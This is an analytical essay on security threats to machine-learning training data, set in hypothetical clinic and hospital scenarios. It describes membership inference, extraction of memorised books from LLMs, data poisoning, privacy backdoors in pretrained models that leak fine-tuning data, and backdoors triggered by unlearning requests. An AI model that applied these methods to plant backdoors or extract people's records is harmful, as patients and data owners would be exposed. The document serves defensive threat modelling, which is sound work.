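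There are also reasons to expect weak results. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues suggest that a model may retain little trace of a document it sees once among a huge number of others. They also point out that documents outside the training data often share many phrases with documents in it, so it can be unclear which documents count as members. If a newspaper changes two words in an agency report, it is debatable whether a model that learned from the original has also learned from the newspaper's version.

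*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) takes the criticism further. To claim a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a researcher needs documents that could equally well have been in the training data but happened not to be. A journalist who suspects that a company trained on her article usually has no such set, because the company didn't leave out similar articles at random. The paper therefore argues that no attack, however good, could give her proof. The clinic doesn't have this problem when it tests its own model, since it can leave out half of its records at random before training.

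### Extraction of passages and whole books

Training data extraction does more direct damage, because the attacker obtains the content of a record. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured it on 200 books and 14 models whose parameters are public. They gave a model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

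p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of the right token, given all the tokens before it. Even if every token had a probability of 90 per cent, p would be only about 0.5 per cent. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1 per cent, or about one success in 1,000 attempts. They repeated the calculation every ten characters throughout each book.

A control test used books from 2025, which couldn't have been in the training data, to check that the models weren't just guessing the text correctly. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold.

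Most models had memorised little of most books, but there were striking exceptions. For three of the models, the table shows how much of two novels each could reproduce, in 50-token pieces, at two levels of probability. All three were trained on the Books3 collection, which contains both novels.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, p at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, p at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, p at least 50% |
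|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B could produce a nearly perfect copy of the first *Harry Potter* book from just its first few words, although it had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3. Similarly, a clinic that fine-tuned a language model on its doctors' notes could find an equally low average rate of memorisation even if the model could reproduce one patient's notes in full.

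Cooper and colleagues suspected from the start that models would be more likely to memorise famous books because they appear in many places. A private note that occurs once may be safer, though an experiment on published books can't establish that. Repetition also makes it harder to trace a leak. Phi 4 had not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it could reproduce well-known quotations from one of the books in the test, probably because it had learned them from other sources. Extraction shows that a text was somewhere in the training data, but not which file it came from.

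Later work by the same group suggests that the threshold of 0.1 per cent understates the risk, because a single attempt often produces a nearly exact copy of a passage near that threshold. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) examines the same question in commercial models, whose developers can add safeguards that publicly released parameters lack.

A record can be easy to identify as training data but hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that LiRA most confidently identified as members, of which 713 were. Even for the most extractable of these, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of obtaining the next 50 tokens. A clinic that tested only for extraction could therefore conclude that its model was safe even though an outsider could still infer who its patients were.

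Extraction also makes theft harder to distinguish from inference. Cooper and colleagues argue that if a model can reproduce a long, distinctive passage, the passage must be encoded in its parameters. If so, a thief who copies the model also takes some of the training data, even without copying the original file.

### The limit that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy limits membership inference without any assumption about the attacker's method. Let D be a training file that contains the woman's record, and D′ the same file without it. Training involves random choices, to which a differentially private algorithm adds noise, so either file could lead to many different models. The definition requires that, for every set S of possible models,

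P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the protection fails.

Now let S contain every model that would lead the attacker to say that her record was in the file. If it was, the probability on the left is the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. Therefore

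TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

This holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows every other record in the file. The next table gives the limit for an FPR of 0.1 per cent, with δ close to zero.

| ε | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 6.9 | 99% |
| 8 | No limit from this inequality |

With ε = 1, the attacker can identify at most about 27 in every 10,000 members at this false-positive rate. With ε = 8, the right-hand side is nearly 3, which sets no limit because a rate cannot exceed 1. Exchanging D and D′ gives a second limit, but at ε = 8 it still allows the attacker to identify up to 99.97 per cent of members.

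Large values of ε are common because strong protection reduces accuracy. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release of statistics. At that value, the inequality limits an attacker's true-positive rate only if the false-positive rate is below about 3 in a billion. Real attacks may be far less successful than this worst-case guarantee allows, but an organisation that uses a large ε has to rely on tests such as LiRA to find out how much its model leaks.

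The result also depends on what counts as one record. If the woman visited the clinic eight times and each visit has its own record, a guarantee of ε = 1 per record gives her only ε = 8 as a patient. The clinic could then report a strong guarantee for its records even though the inequality gives her no protection at this false-positive rate.

### STRIDE-AI and the replacement of one record

Mauri and Damiani similarly define the confidentiality of a training set by comparing two models, one trained on the original set and one trained on a copy with a single entry replaced by a random one. The set is confidential if an observer of the first model can infer the same information about the original entry as an observer of the second.

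Their example of a failure is a nearest-neighbour model, which gives each new case the label of the most similar case in its training data. At the clinic, such a model would rank a new patient by finding the most similar former patient. The model needs the stored records to work, so whoever runs it also receives the training file. If the clinic gave this model to an outside company, it would disclose all 1,000 records without an attack.

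The comparison excludes conclusions that don't depend on a person's record. Suppose the triage model has learned that smokers have more heart disease, and the insurer raises a man's premium because he smokes. The man may object, but the clinic hasn't disclosed his record, because the insurer would have reached the same conclusion if the clinic had replaced his record with another or if he had never been a patient.

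On a strict reading, however, no useful model meets Mauri and Damiani's definition. If replacing one record makes no difference to what the model reveals, the clinic could replace all 1,000, one at a time, and the model would still reveal the same things, so it would have learned nothing from the file. Differential privacy avoids this problem because ε permits a small difference at each step. The definition needs a similar tolerance before anyone can use it to test a model.

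### A secret about the whole file

In property inference, the attacker might want to know whether 30 or 40 per cent of the clinic's patients come from one poor district. The attacker trains one group of reference models on files with the 30 per cent share and another on files with the 40 per cent share, then checks which group the clinic's model resembles more. Vassilev and colleagues describe versions for attackers who can see the model's parameters, the probabilities in its answers or only the labels. An attack by Chaudhari and others can recover the exact share. Poisoning the data beforehand can make property inference more effective.

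Replacing one record would change the 40 per cent share by at most 0.1 percentage points. If Mauri and Damiani's definition allowed a small tolerance, a file could therefore satisfy it even though the attacker learned exactly what the clinic wanted to hide.

The same arithmetic helps explain why researchers have had poor results using differential privacy against these attacks. Two files with shares of 30 and 40 per cent differ in at least 100 of the 1,000 records. Even with ε = 0.1 for each record, the limit for all 100 is ε = 10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the inequality then no longer restricts the attacker.

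Whether this is a leak depends partly on where the fact comes from. If 40 per cent of all heart patients in the region live in that district, a good model may reveal the share because it has learned something true about the region, which the clinic can hardly claim as its secret. But if the share is high because the clinic has a confidential contract with the district, the model reveals something about the clinic that outsiders weren't supposed to know.

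### Membership of a public document

If someone shows that a language model was trained on a particular newspaper article that anyone can read, they reveal that the developer used the article, but they don't reveal any secret content.

Membership revealed a diagnosis at the clinic because the file contained only heart patients. A collection of web pages has no such condition for entry, so a page's inclusion reveals little about the people it describes. The developer may still want to keep its list of sources secret from competitors, in which case discovering that a page was included discloses proprietary information. The newspaper might regard the test as a legitimate way to find out how the developer had used its work, and think that the developer was the one that had to justify its conduct.

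Extracting a public book such as *Harry Potter* from a model may harm the publisher, but it doesn't reveal anything secret. The experiments by Cooper and colleagues are evidence about confidentiality only because a model could memorise a private document in the same way.

### Privacy or confidentiality as the name

Vassilev and colleagues classify all these inferences under privacy, the usual term among researchers who study attacks on machine learning. They use "data confidentiality" more narrowly, to mean the protection of data during training. In their terms, a clinic could keep its data confidential and still suffer a privacy attack afterwards.

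Mo and colleagues classify membership inference and the reconstruction of records as attacks on confidentiality. They sometimes use "confidentiality" and "privacy" interchangeably, because the confidentiality of data usually stands for the privacy of its owners. Siva Kumar and colleagues also classify membership inference under confidentiality, and *FiMMIA* (2025), a paper on the same attack, refers to preserving "training data confidentiality".

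Mo and colleagues also rank the attacks, with reconstruction as a complete loss of privacy and membership inference as the mildest kind. That ranking fits a web collection better than the clinic's file, where membership alone reveals the diagnosis. Their third category is inferring a person's private attributes. They regard the three categories as covering the whole range of privacy attacks, but they leave out property inference.

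The table below applies three tests to the attacks. The first comes from FIPS 199, which defines confidentiality by authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. The second uses privacy in the everyday sense of harm to a person. The third is Mauri and Damiani's comparison, with a small tolerance.

| What the attacker learns | Is it restricted information? | Does it expose a person? | Would replacing one record prevent it? |
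|---|---|---|---|
| That a woman is in the heart clinic's file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sentence that occurs only in one doctor's note | Yes | Yes, if it identifies the patient | Yes |
| The share of patients from one district | Yes, if the clinic keeps it secret | No | No |
| That a developer used a public article | Only if the developer keeps its sources secret | Usually not | Yes, if no copies remain |

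The terms "privacy" and "confidentiality" don't reliably show what a writer includes under them. The everyday sense of "privacy" is too narrow to cover property inference. Vassilev and colleagues can include it only because they define a privacy compromise as a leak of restricted or proprietary information, which is close to what FIPS 199 means by a loss of confidentiality. Mauri and Damiani use the word "confidentiality", but their comparison misses the clinic's secret and can classify the use of a public article as a breach.

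FIPS 199's definition of confidentiality seems the better choice for a mapping by security property. It covers both the theft of the file and the leak of the same information through the model, and it includes personal privacy. The entry should also record whether a person's information is exposed, since the clinic may owe duties to its patients that don't apply when only its own information is exposed.

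Using the model to identify earlier patients was unauthorised, even though the clinic allowed the employee to query it. The clinic's permission covered only questions about new patients. Similarly, a receptionist's permission to answer the telephone doesn't include telling callers who has an appointment.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Analysts could settle the dispute over whether to call this a breach of privacy or of confidentiality by stating who learned what information and who had the right to restrict it. For example, "The insurer learned that a woman was a patient, although the clinic had promised to keep this secret" describes the same event under either name.

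Developers could test whether a model leaks by randomly leaving some eligible documents out of its training data. Outside researchers could run their attacks on both the included and excluded documents, without knowing which were which, and report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent or less. For commercial language models, this would provide the fair comparison that most earlier tests lacked. It would also show whether the modest results of Hayes and colleagues hold for much larger models and after fine-tuning on small private files, where repetition may make the attacks stronger.

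Even good measurements would not settle how much an attacker has to learn before it counts as disclosure. If the employee's estimate rises from 1 to 17 per cent, the woman's diagnosis is still only a guess, and a strict reader of FIPS 199 might say that nobody has disclosed anything. The insurer could still refuse to cover her because of that guess. To set a threshold, researchers would need to know how insurers and employers act on uncertain information about a person's health, which they can't learn from experiments on models.

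## Attacks that breach several properties, and properties beyond the three

A single attack can breach several of the three properties, and some attacks may breach a property outside them. The insurance company's employee threatens confidentiality by querying the clinic's triage model, while the contractor, who can only change the model's training file, threatens integrity or availability. If the employee, who has only query access, works with the contractor, the contractor can change the training file to make the model reveal more about the people in that file.

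### Poisoned records that expose another person's record

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) combines data poisoning with membership inference and similar attacks. The attacker adds records to the training data once, before training, and can afterwards only query the model. The attacker aims to learn something about someone else's record.

The employee needs to add records that make the model's behaviour depend as much as possible on whether the woman's record is in the clinic's file. Adding many correct copies of her record would reduce that dependence, because the model would then recognise her record whether or not the original was in the file. The employee would learn less than before.

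This can work perfectly with a nearest-neighbour model. Suppose the clinic's model finds the five most similar records and takes the majority label, and the woman's true label is "urgent". The contractor adds four copies of her record, two labelled "urgent" and two "routine", and a fifth record that differs very slightly from hers, labelled "routine". If her real record is in the file, it and the four copies are the five nearest, and the majority label is "urgent" by three to two. Otherwise, the slightly different record is the fifth nearest, and the majority label is "routine". The employee can therefore learn from one query whether she is a patient, as long as no other patient's record is as close to hers as the slightly different one.

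Neural networks don't have such exact ties, so Tramèr and colleagues added several copies of the target record, all with the same wrong label. The model learns to predict the wrong label, which makes the correctly labelled original an outlier, and outliers are the easiest records to identify. For one picture of a ship, models trained without poisoning were at least 99.98 per cent confident that it was a ship, whether or not they had trained on it. With 16 mislabelled copies, their confidence was between 0.4 and 28.5 per cent if they had trained on the original and at most 2.4 per cent if they hadn't. Any confidence above 2.4 per cent therefore showed that the model had trained on the original.

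They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, which contains 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, and trained each model on a random half. Eight mislabelled copies, about 0.03 per cent of a model's training data, raised the true-positive rate from 7 to 59 per cent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. To identify half of the targeted members, an attacker would wrongly flag 24 per cent of non-members without poisoning, but only 0.05 per cent with it.

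The records that had been safest lost the most protection. For the 5 per cent of pictures that were originally hardest to identify, four poisoned copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1 to 43 per cent. At the clinic, poisoning could remove the protection the 75-year-old had because his case was so typical, and he could do nothing about it.

Tramèr and colleagues say in their summary that their targeted attacks improve inference by one to two orders of magnitude while poisoning less than 0.1 per cent of the data. That share does not apply to all their experiments. In a test on a language model, the attacker tried to guess a random six-digit number in the training text. Poisoning reduced the median number of guesses from 9,018 to 230, but the 64 poisoned passages made up about 0.3 per cent of the text, and the attacker also had to choose the words that came before the number.

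The attack can also harm the target's results. If the woman does need urgent care, the copies that expose her as a patient would probably also make the model rank her as routine. The contractor breaches the file's integrity by adding the copies, the model loses integrity when it misranks her, and the employee breaches her confidentiality with a query. An analyst who recorded only the employee's query would overlook the easiest defence, which is to look for identical records with contradictory labels. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to hide their poison, so this check would catch the simplest version of the attack.

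### Secrets that the attacker has never seen

Membership inference requires the attacker to know the target record or one very like it. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) relaxes that requirement. Its attacker knows only the form of a secret, for example that the training text contains "SSN number for Alice is" followed by a nine-digit social security number.

The attacker adds decoy records that have the same opening as the real one but random numbers, and makes training lower the probability of those numbers. The model can then no longer treat all nine-digit numbers as roughly equally plausible, so it memorises the real one as an isolated exception. An attacker who controls the training can do this by changing the loss function. One who can only add data puts a short string of words or symbols in front of each decoy, calculated on a similar model so that ordinary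 training on the decoy has nearly the same effect.

With the data-only version, Al Mamun and colleagues targeted 100 secrets in each of nine language models. Each poisoned model would produce between 54 and 100 per cent of its secrets with a probability above 50 per cent, compared with at most 1 per cent without poisoning. Adding more poison didn't always help. In a test on one secret, 100 poisoned records worked better than 50 or 500.

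Differential privacy should limit all these attacks, because its guarantee covers any training file, including a poisoned one. Al Mamun and colleagues claim to get around it by comparing the model's loss on many candidate numbers instead of asking for the secret, but their results don't support this. The real number ranked first only when they added so little noise that they list ε as infinite, so there was no guarantee to break. At ε = 10, it scored below the average wrong number. A fairer conclusion is that the models that remained useful in this experiment had no meaningful protection.

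### Encrypted joint training

Suppose the clinic and the partner hospital want to train one model on their combined records without showing them to each other. Secure multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic protocols, lets them do so and guarantees that neither learns anything beyond the agreed result. But that result is the model, which is the source of the leak. The protocol also doesn't control which records each party supplies, so a dishonest hospital could follow every step correctly and still poison the model to expose information about the clinic's patients.

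If the hospital controlled half of the training data, it wouldn't need to pick a target. Tramèr and colleagues tested an attacker who gives all of their own records the same label, which makes everyone else's records with other labels stand out. When the attacker identified half of the other party's pictures, poisoning cut the false-positive rate from 24 to 3 per cent, the eightfold improvement that they report for untargeted attacks. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, though, poisoning raised the true-positive rate only from 9 to 16 per cent, so an insurer that needed to be nearly certain about each person would gain much less.

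If the clinic could look at the hospital's records, it would notice at once that they all had the same label. The encryption that keeps those records confidential also prevents this integrity check. The parties could have the protocol reject files with suspiciously uniform labels, but an attacker who knew the rule could choose a subtler pattern. Limiting each record's influence, as in differential privacy, doesn't depend on recognising the poisoned records.

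### Pretrained models that leak fine-tuning data

An attacker may not need access to the clinic's file. Many developers download a pretrained model and fine-tune it on their own data. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that whoever supplies the model can alter its parameters so that fine-tuning writes individual records into them.

They call the altered part a data trap. In its simplest form, it is one unit of a neural network, which takes a record x and calculates

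h = max(0, w · x + b)

The attacker sets the weights w and the bias b so that very few records make h positive. When a record x does, a training step changes w by −c × x and b by −c, where c depends on the learning rate and the loss. Dividing the first change by the second gives x. Suppose a patient's age and blood pressure, scaled to between 0 and 1, are 0.6 and 0.8, and c is 10. The weights change by −6 and −8 and the bias by −10, so an attacker who knows the original weights and bias can recover 0.6 and 0.8. The attacker also designs the rest of the network to make c large. The same step then pushes h so low that no later record can make it positive and overwrite the first.

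Some traps fail, for example when two records activate the same trap in one step and leave a mixture. Still, most of the pictures Feng and Tramèr recovered from a small network were almost indistinguishable from the originals. They also recovered dozens of records from larger text and image models. These reconstructions require access to the fine-tuned parameters. With queries alone, the attacker could recover whole records only from simple models, but could still infer membership with perfect accuracy.

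The leak from the tampered model came close to the worst case that differential privacy permits, so developers can't count on real attacks being weaker. Feng and Tramèr therefore consider values such as ε > 9 insecure unless the developer trusts the model's supplier. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), whose separate paper has the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors*, poisoned pretrained models so that later membership inference was more successful and required only queries to the fine-tuned model.

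*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method for language models. The supplier trains the model to repeat a query from its training data that begins with a given word when it receives a secret instruction. After a customer fine-tunes the model, the same instruction retrieves the customer's queries. In the best practical case, the method recovered 76.3 per cent of 5,000 queries word for word, and 94.9 per cent when the attacker knew which opening words occurred in the data. If the clinic fine-tuned a model to summarise referral letters, each query would be a letter, so the attacker would obtain the most sensitive part of the data.

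The attack works because the software also trains the model to predict the queries, which is the default in several popular fine-tuning tools. A clinic that trained its model to predict only the summaries should be much safer from it. Testing the downloaded model would be less reliable, because the altered models did as well as normal ones on standard tests. When the secret instruction was a string of meaningless letters, asking for training data in plain English also revealed little more from the altered models than from an unaltered one.

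In all these cases, the clinic's file stays as the cardiologist approved it. The integrity failure is in the pretrained model, and it may have happened before the clinic collected any data. A digital signature on the model wouldn't help if the supplier is the attacker, because the signature would be genuine. The clinic could record a loss of integrity for the pretrained model and a loss of confidentiality for the file, but a table that covers only attacks on training data would leave out the first.

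### Deletion requests that activate a backdoor

Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in many circumstances require an organisation to erase their data. Zhang, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) describe machine unlearning as a way to apply this right to trained models. Exact unlearning retrains the model, or the affected part of it, without the deleted records. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing parameters to achieve a similar effect with less computation. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) also presents unlearning as a defence, since it can remove the effects of poisoned records and protect deleted ones from membership inference.

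Attackers can use the same service to activate a backdoor. In *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023), the attacker submits some records that create a backdoor and others that cancel its effect. The trained model passes its tests. The attacker then asks the service to delete the second kind, and the backdoor starts to work. *ReVeil* (2025) uses the same approach.

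*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that an organisation would not catch by checking the labels of such records, or block by checking who submitted the records it is asked to delete. All the attacker's pictures keep their correct labels, and the attacker asks only for the deletion of their own submissions. By comparison, *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attack that, according to Zhao and colleagues, may require deleting records that the attacker never submitted.

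On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues used 1 per cent of the training pictures to create the backdoor and another 3 per cent to suppress it. Before any deletions, the trigger worked on 8.9 per cent of pictures. After 250 pictures were removed by exact unlearning, it worked on 89.0 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed. With approximate unlearning, the backdoor worked about as well, but ordinary accuracy fell by 10 percentage points or more, which an owner might notice. But deleting the same number of harmless pictures caused a similar fall, so the lower accuracy wouldn't indicate an attack.

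Exact unlearning offers no protection because it produces a model trained without the suppressing records, and the remaining poison gives such a model a backdoor. The experiments covered only two image datasets with ten classes each, so it is uncertain how well the attack would work on patients' forms or on large language models.

"Integrity" is a reasonable label for the effect, but it may lead a custodian to check records only when they arrive. In this attack, the model changes after a deletion that the clinic was right, and perhaps obliged, to carry out. The clinic therefore also needs to require staff to repeat the backdoor tests after each deletion, before doctors use the new model. The 2023 paper proposes two ways to recognise suspicious deletion requests and reports that they were effective against its own attack. The clinic may not be free to refuse a suspicious request, but it could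 withhold the new model until it has found the rest of the attacker's records.

### Defences that weaken other protections

Unlearning and encrypted training protect privacy but can make a model's integrity harder to protect. Defending integrity can also weaken confidentiality. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor planted by Souly and colleagues, so the owner of a suspicious pretrained model might fine-tune it for longer. But Zhang and colleagues found that, with the backdoor that makes a model repeat its training queries, more passes through the customer's data could make extraction more successful, because the model learned the queries better. The clinic would need to know which kind of backdoor it faced to tell whether more training would help.

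Limiting the influence of unusual records has mixed effects too. Tramèr and colleagues capped the loss that any one record could contribute during training. A moderate cap weakened targeted poisoning but hardly affected ordinary membership inference and had no effect on the untargeted attack. A much stricter cap reduced ordinary inference almost to guessing, although poisoning could still make it up to three times as successful. The stricter cap also lowered the model's accuracy from 91 to 87 per cent. If the clinic's model lost as much accuracy, it would misrank 13 per cent of referrals instead of 9. That is just below the 15 per cent at which the clinic might declare the model unavailable, so a fairly small amount of poisoning could push it over.

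The clinic faces a similar conflict over its records of who submitted what. To find the rest of an attacker's records after a suspicious deletion, it has to keep a record of who submitted the deleted ones. A genuine patient who asks the clinic to delete her data may object to that. Keeping only the date and a code for the submitter would reveal less, but the clinic would still have to justify keeping them.

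An analyst who gives each attack one label and each label one set of controls is unlikely to notice these conflicts. To find them, the clinic has to check how each control affects the other properties and repeat its main tests whenever it adds one.

### Whether three properties are enough

Several writers have proposed additions to confidentiality, integrity and availability. STRIDE treats authenticity, non-repudiation and authorisation as separate properties. Many researchers treat privacy as separate from confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which someone gets around the restrictions on a generative model. Donn Parker, an American security consultant, proposed possession (control of the information), authenticity and utility (the information's usefulness).

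Anyone can define another property, so one should be added only if it leads to a requirement for training data that confidentiality, integrity and availability do not cover. The table below applies this test, using the full definitions in FIPS 199.

| Proposed property | Example of a requirement for the clinic | Would the three lead to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Each record from the partner hospital has the hospital's valid signature | Yes, under integrity |
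| Non-repudiation | A log that the contractor can't alter shows who entered each label | Yes, under integrity |
| Authorisation | Training runs exclude records whose owners haven't permitted that use | No |
| Privacy | After a valid request, the clinic removes a patient's record from the file and its influence from the models | No |
| Misuse | The fine-tuning data contains no signed prescriptions that a model could learn to forge | No |
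| Possession | The clinic finds out within a day if it loses control of any copy of the file, even an encrypted one | Only on a broad reading of confidentiality |
| Utility | A trial model trained on purchased heart scans does clearly better than guessing | Yes, under availability |

FIPS 199 explicitly includes authenticity and non-repudiation in integrity, so listing them separately adds nothing that the three properties lack. Separate entries are still worthwhile as a reminder, because people using a checklist may not have the full definition in mind. An analyst who thinks of integrity as "nobody has changed the file" may not ask whether the records were genuine when they arrived. In the solar power case, separate entries made it easier to see what the signatures left unprotected.

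Authorisation is a separate property because permission to see data isn't always permission to train on it. Suppose a photo library lets the clinic use its scans for teaching only, and the clinic trains a model on them. The clinic has broken the agreement, although nobody has seen a scan they weren't allowed to see, no scan has changed and everyone still has access. Most breaches of authorisation, however, lead to a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. If an analyst who may only read the file gains permission to change it, for example, the danger is to integrity.

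Privacy also extends beyond confidentiality, integrity and availability. FIPS 199 includes personal privacy in confidentiality, but only as far as it concerns access and disclosure. A patient's right to have her record erased applies even if the clinic has kept it secret. Integrity doesn't cover this right either, because it protects records against improper destruction but doesn't require the clinic to delete any. An analyst who considered only the three properties could therefore design a system that keeps records secret but can't delete them.

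Whether the three properties cover misuse depends on how the harm comes about. If an attacker poisons the fine-tuning data so that a language model ignores its restrictions, the model has lost integrity. But a user might also persuade an unpoisoned model to forge a prescription, which it can do convincingly because it learned from thousands of real ones. The training data was genuine and complete, and the forgery need not reveal any patient's details. The clinic can reduce this risk by choosing what to leave out of the file, but the three properties don't cover that choice.

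Parker's idea of possession covers cases such as the theft of an analyst's laptop with an encrypted copy of the file. The thief can't read it, and the clinic still has the original. On a strict reading, the clinic has lost none of the three properties, but it should want to know about the theft because the thief might find the password later. Deletion requests are also harder to honour if nobody knows where all the copies are. Data traps extend the problem to models, since anyone who has the altered parameters may also have some of the patients' records. But most organisations could treat a list of copies as a control for confidentiality, so the argument for making possession a separate property is weaker than the argument for privacy.

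The property of utility helps in thinking about files that are intact but worthless, such as a set of "unlearnable" scans. FIPS 199 already covers such files under availability, which includes reliable use.

The test lets in too many properties. "The file includes at least 100 women under 50" is also a sensible requirement that the three properties might miss, and so are many rules about copyright or fairness. If the clinic added a property for each one, its list would soon be too long to use, and staff would have to grade properties that hardly apply to most assets. Someone who wants to keep to three can therefore argue that permission, deletion and content belong in the clinic's legal and quality checks. That works if those checks exist and someone compares them with the security requirements. If the clinic handles deletion only as a legal matter, the person who approves a deletion request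 may not know that the new model needs another test for backdoors.

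## Building a mapping for one system, step by step

The heart clinic could check all 1,000 of its records by hand. A larger organisation can't, so its analyst has to work out which attacks matter and which controls would stop them. Suppose a group of six hospitals wants a language model that reads a patient's discharge letter, drafts a short summary for the family doctor and marks the follow-up as "urgent" or "routine". A hospital doctor signs each draft before it goes out.

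In this hypothetical example, the group downloads a pretrained model and fine-tunes it on 10 million documents. It has scraped 6.8 million web pages about health and taken 3 million medical articles from a public data set, which lists each article's web address and hash. The other 200,000 documents are its own discharge letters. Staff at an outside contractor label each letter with a summary and a follow-up rating for the model to learn from.

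### Who can read, change and delete the data

The analyst starts by listing the data assets and what people can do to each of them. Trike, an open-source threat-modelling method, has a similar step, in which analysts fill in a table of actors, assets and four actions: create, read, update and delete. Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture*, warn that Trike is hard to apply to large, complex systems. The hospital group's analyst keeps the table short by listing roles instead of individuals.

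| Asset | Who can read it | Who can add to it or change it | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone | Website owners until the download, data engineers afterwards | The same people |
| Public articles | Anyone | Owners of the host websites until the download, data engineers afterwards | The same people |
| Discharge letters | Treating staff, labellers, data engineers | Doctors, records staff, data engineers | Records staff, data engineers |
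| Labels | Labellers, data engineers | Labellers, data engineers | Data engineers |
| Merged training file | Data engineers | Data engineers | Data engineers |
| Backup of the training file | Two IT administrators | Two IT administrators | Two IT administrators |

The data engineers can do anything to the merged file. Marchal and colleagues consider a malicious storage platform a bigger poisoning threat than a malicious data source, because whoever controls the storage can see and change the whole training set. The engineers' software has the same access they do. An attacker who compromised the library that packs the data for transfer could alter letters that nobody at the hospitals had tampered with.

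Many other people need write access to the letters to do their jobs. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, documentation staff and research coordinators among the insiders who could poison a medical model without access to its code. The group can't withdraw these permissions, so it needs a way to check how people use them.

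### Ratings in FIPS 199 notation

FIPS 199 grades an impact partly by what the organisation can still do. According to NIST, the impact is low if the organisation performs its main functions noticeably less well, and moderate if it performs them significantly less well. It is high if the organisation can't perform one of them at all, or if people could die or suffer life-threatening injuries. The analyst gives the assets these ratings:

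SC (web pages) = {(confidentiality, not applicable), (integrity, high), (availability, low)}

SC (public articles) = {(confidentiality, not applicable), (integrity, high), (availability, low)}

SC (discharge letters) = {(confidentiality, high), (integrity, high), (availability, low)}

SC (labels) = {(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, high), (availability, moderate)}

Anyone can already read the web pages and articles, so their confidentiality rating is "not applicable", which NIST allows only for confidentiality. Their integrity rating is high because the group trains the model on them. A misleading page does the hospitals little harm on a website, but in the training data it could plant a backdoor that makes the model mark a patient with a failing heart as routine.

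The heart clinic rated the confidentiality of its records as moderate. But some of the hospital letters contain the new address of a patient who has left a violent partner, so a leak could lead to a death. The labels mention diagnoses but no names or addresses. The letters' availability rating is low because the originals are in the hospitals' record system. The labels exist only in the training data, and the contractor would need five months to write them again.

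For a whole information system, NIST takes the highest rating of any information in it, known as the high water mark. The system that stores this training data therefore gets high for confidentiality and integrity and moderate for availability. NIST assumes, for simplicity, that these ratings also cover the worst that could happen to the programs running on the system. That is doubtful for a model. If the hospitals come to depend on the summaries, losing the model could keep patients in beds that others need, even if every document is safe. The analyst therefore rates the model separately:

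SC (model) = {(confidentiality, high), (integrity, high), (availability, moderate)}

Confidentiality is high because the model may have memorised letters. Availability is moderate because the doctors could write the summaries themselves, but would discharge patients more slowly.

NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS 200)* also requires US federal agencies to apply controls from NIST's catalogue, which has low, moderate and high baselines of minimum controls. A hospital group could start from the same baselines, but it would still have to work out how someone might attack this particular model.

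### Attacks that each capability allows

The analyst now takes the capabilities in the access table, adds those that don't involve the data directly, and lists the attacks each one makes possible. An attack stays on the list only if a plausible attacker has the capability and the resources to use it.

| Capability | Who has it | Attacks that stay | Attacks struck out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish web pages | Anyone | Planting a backdoor, spreading false medical advice | Ruining the model for most letters |
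| Buy an expired domain that hosted public articles | Anyone | Replacing the articles | None |
| Write labels | 30 labellers | Marking one ward's urgent letters as routine | None |
| Influence what letters contain | Patients, doctors, records staff | Planting a backdoor by editing letters | Planting a backdoor through fake patients |
| Write to the merged file | Four data engineers, or an intruder with a stolen password | Adding mislabelled copies, copying the file, encrypting it | None |
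| Query the model | 3,000 hospital doctors | Extracting letters | Membership inference by an insurer |
| Supply the pretrained model | Its developer, or anyone who uploads an altered copy | Making it store the letters | None |
| Take part in joint training | Nobody | None | Attacks by dishonest participants |

An attacker would probably need hundreds of thousands of web pages to ruin the model for most letters, and the group would notice the damage in its ordinary accuracy tests. The insurer can't query the model, and no outsider can take part in training because the group trains the model alone.

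The fake patients come from a hypothetical scenario by Abtahi and colleagues, in which a group of people book visits and recite scripted histories that an AI note-taker enters in the medical records. They estimate the cost at $50,000 to $200,000, have low confidence in the scenario and know of no precedent. The attack is even less plausible here, because a discharge letter follows a hospital stay. Planting 250 letters would take about 250 admissions, and each impostor would have to fool the doctors on the ward.

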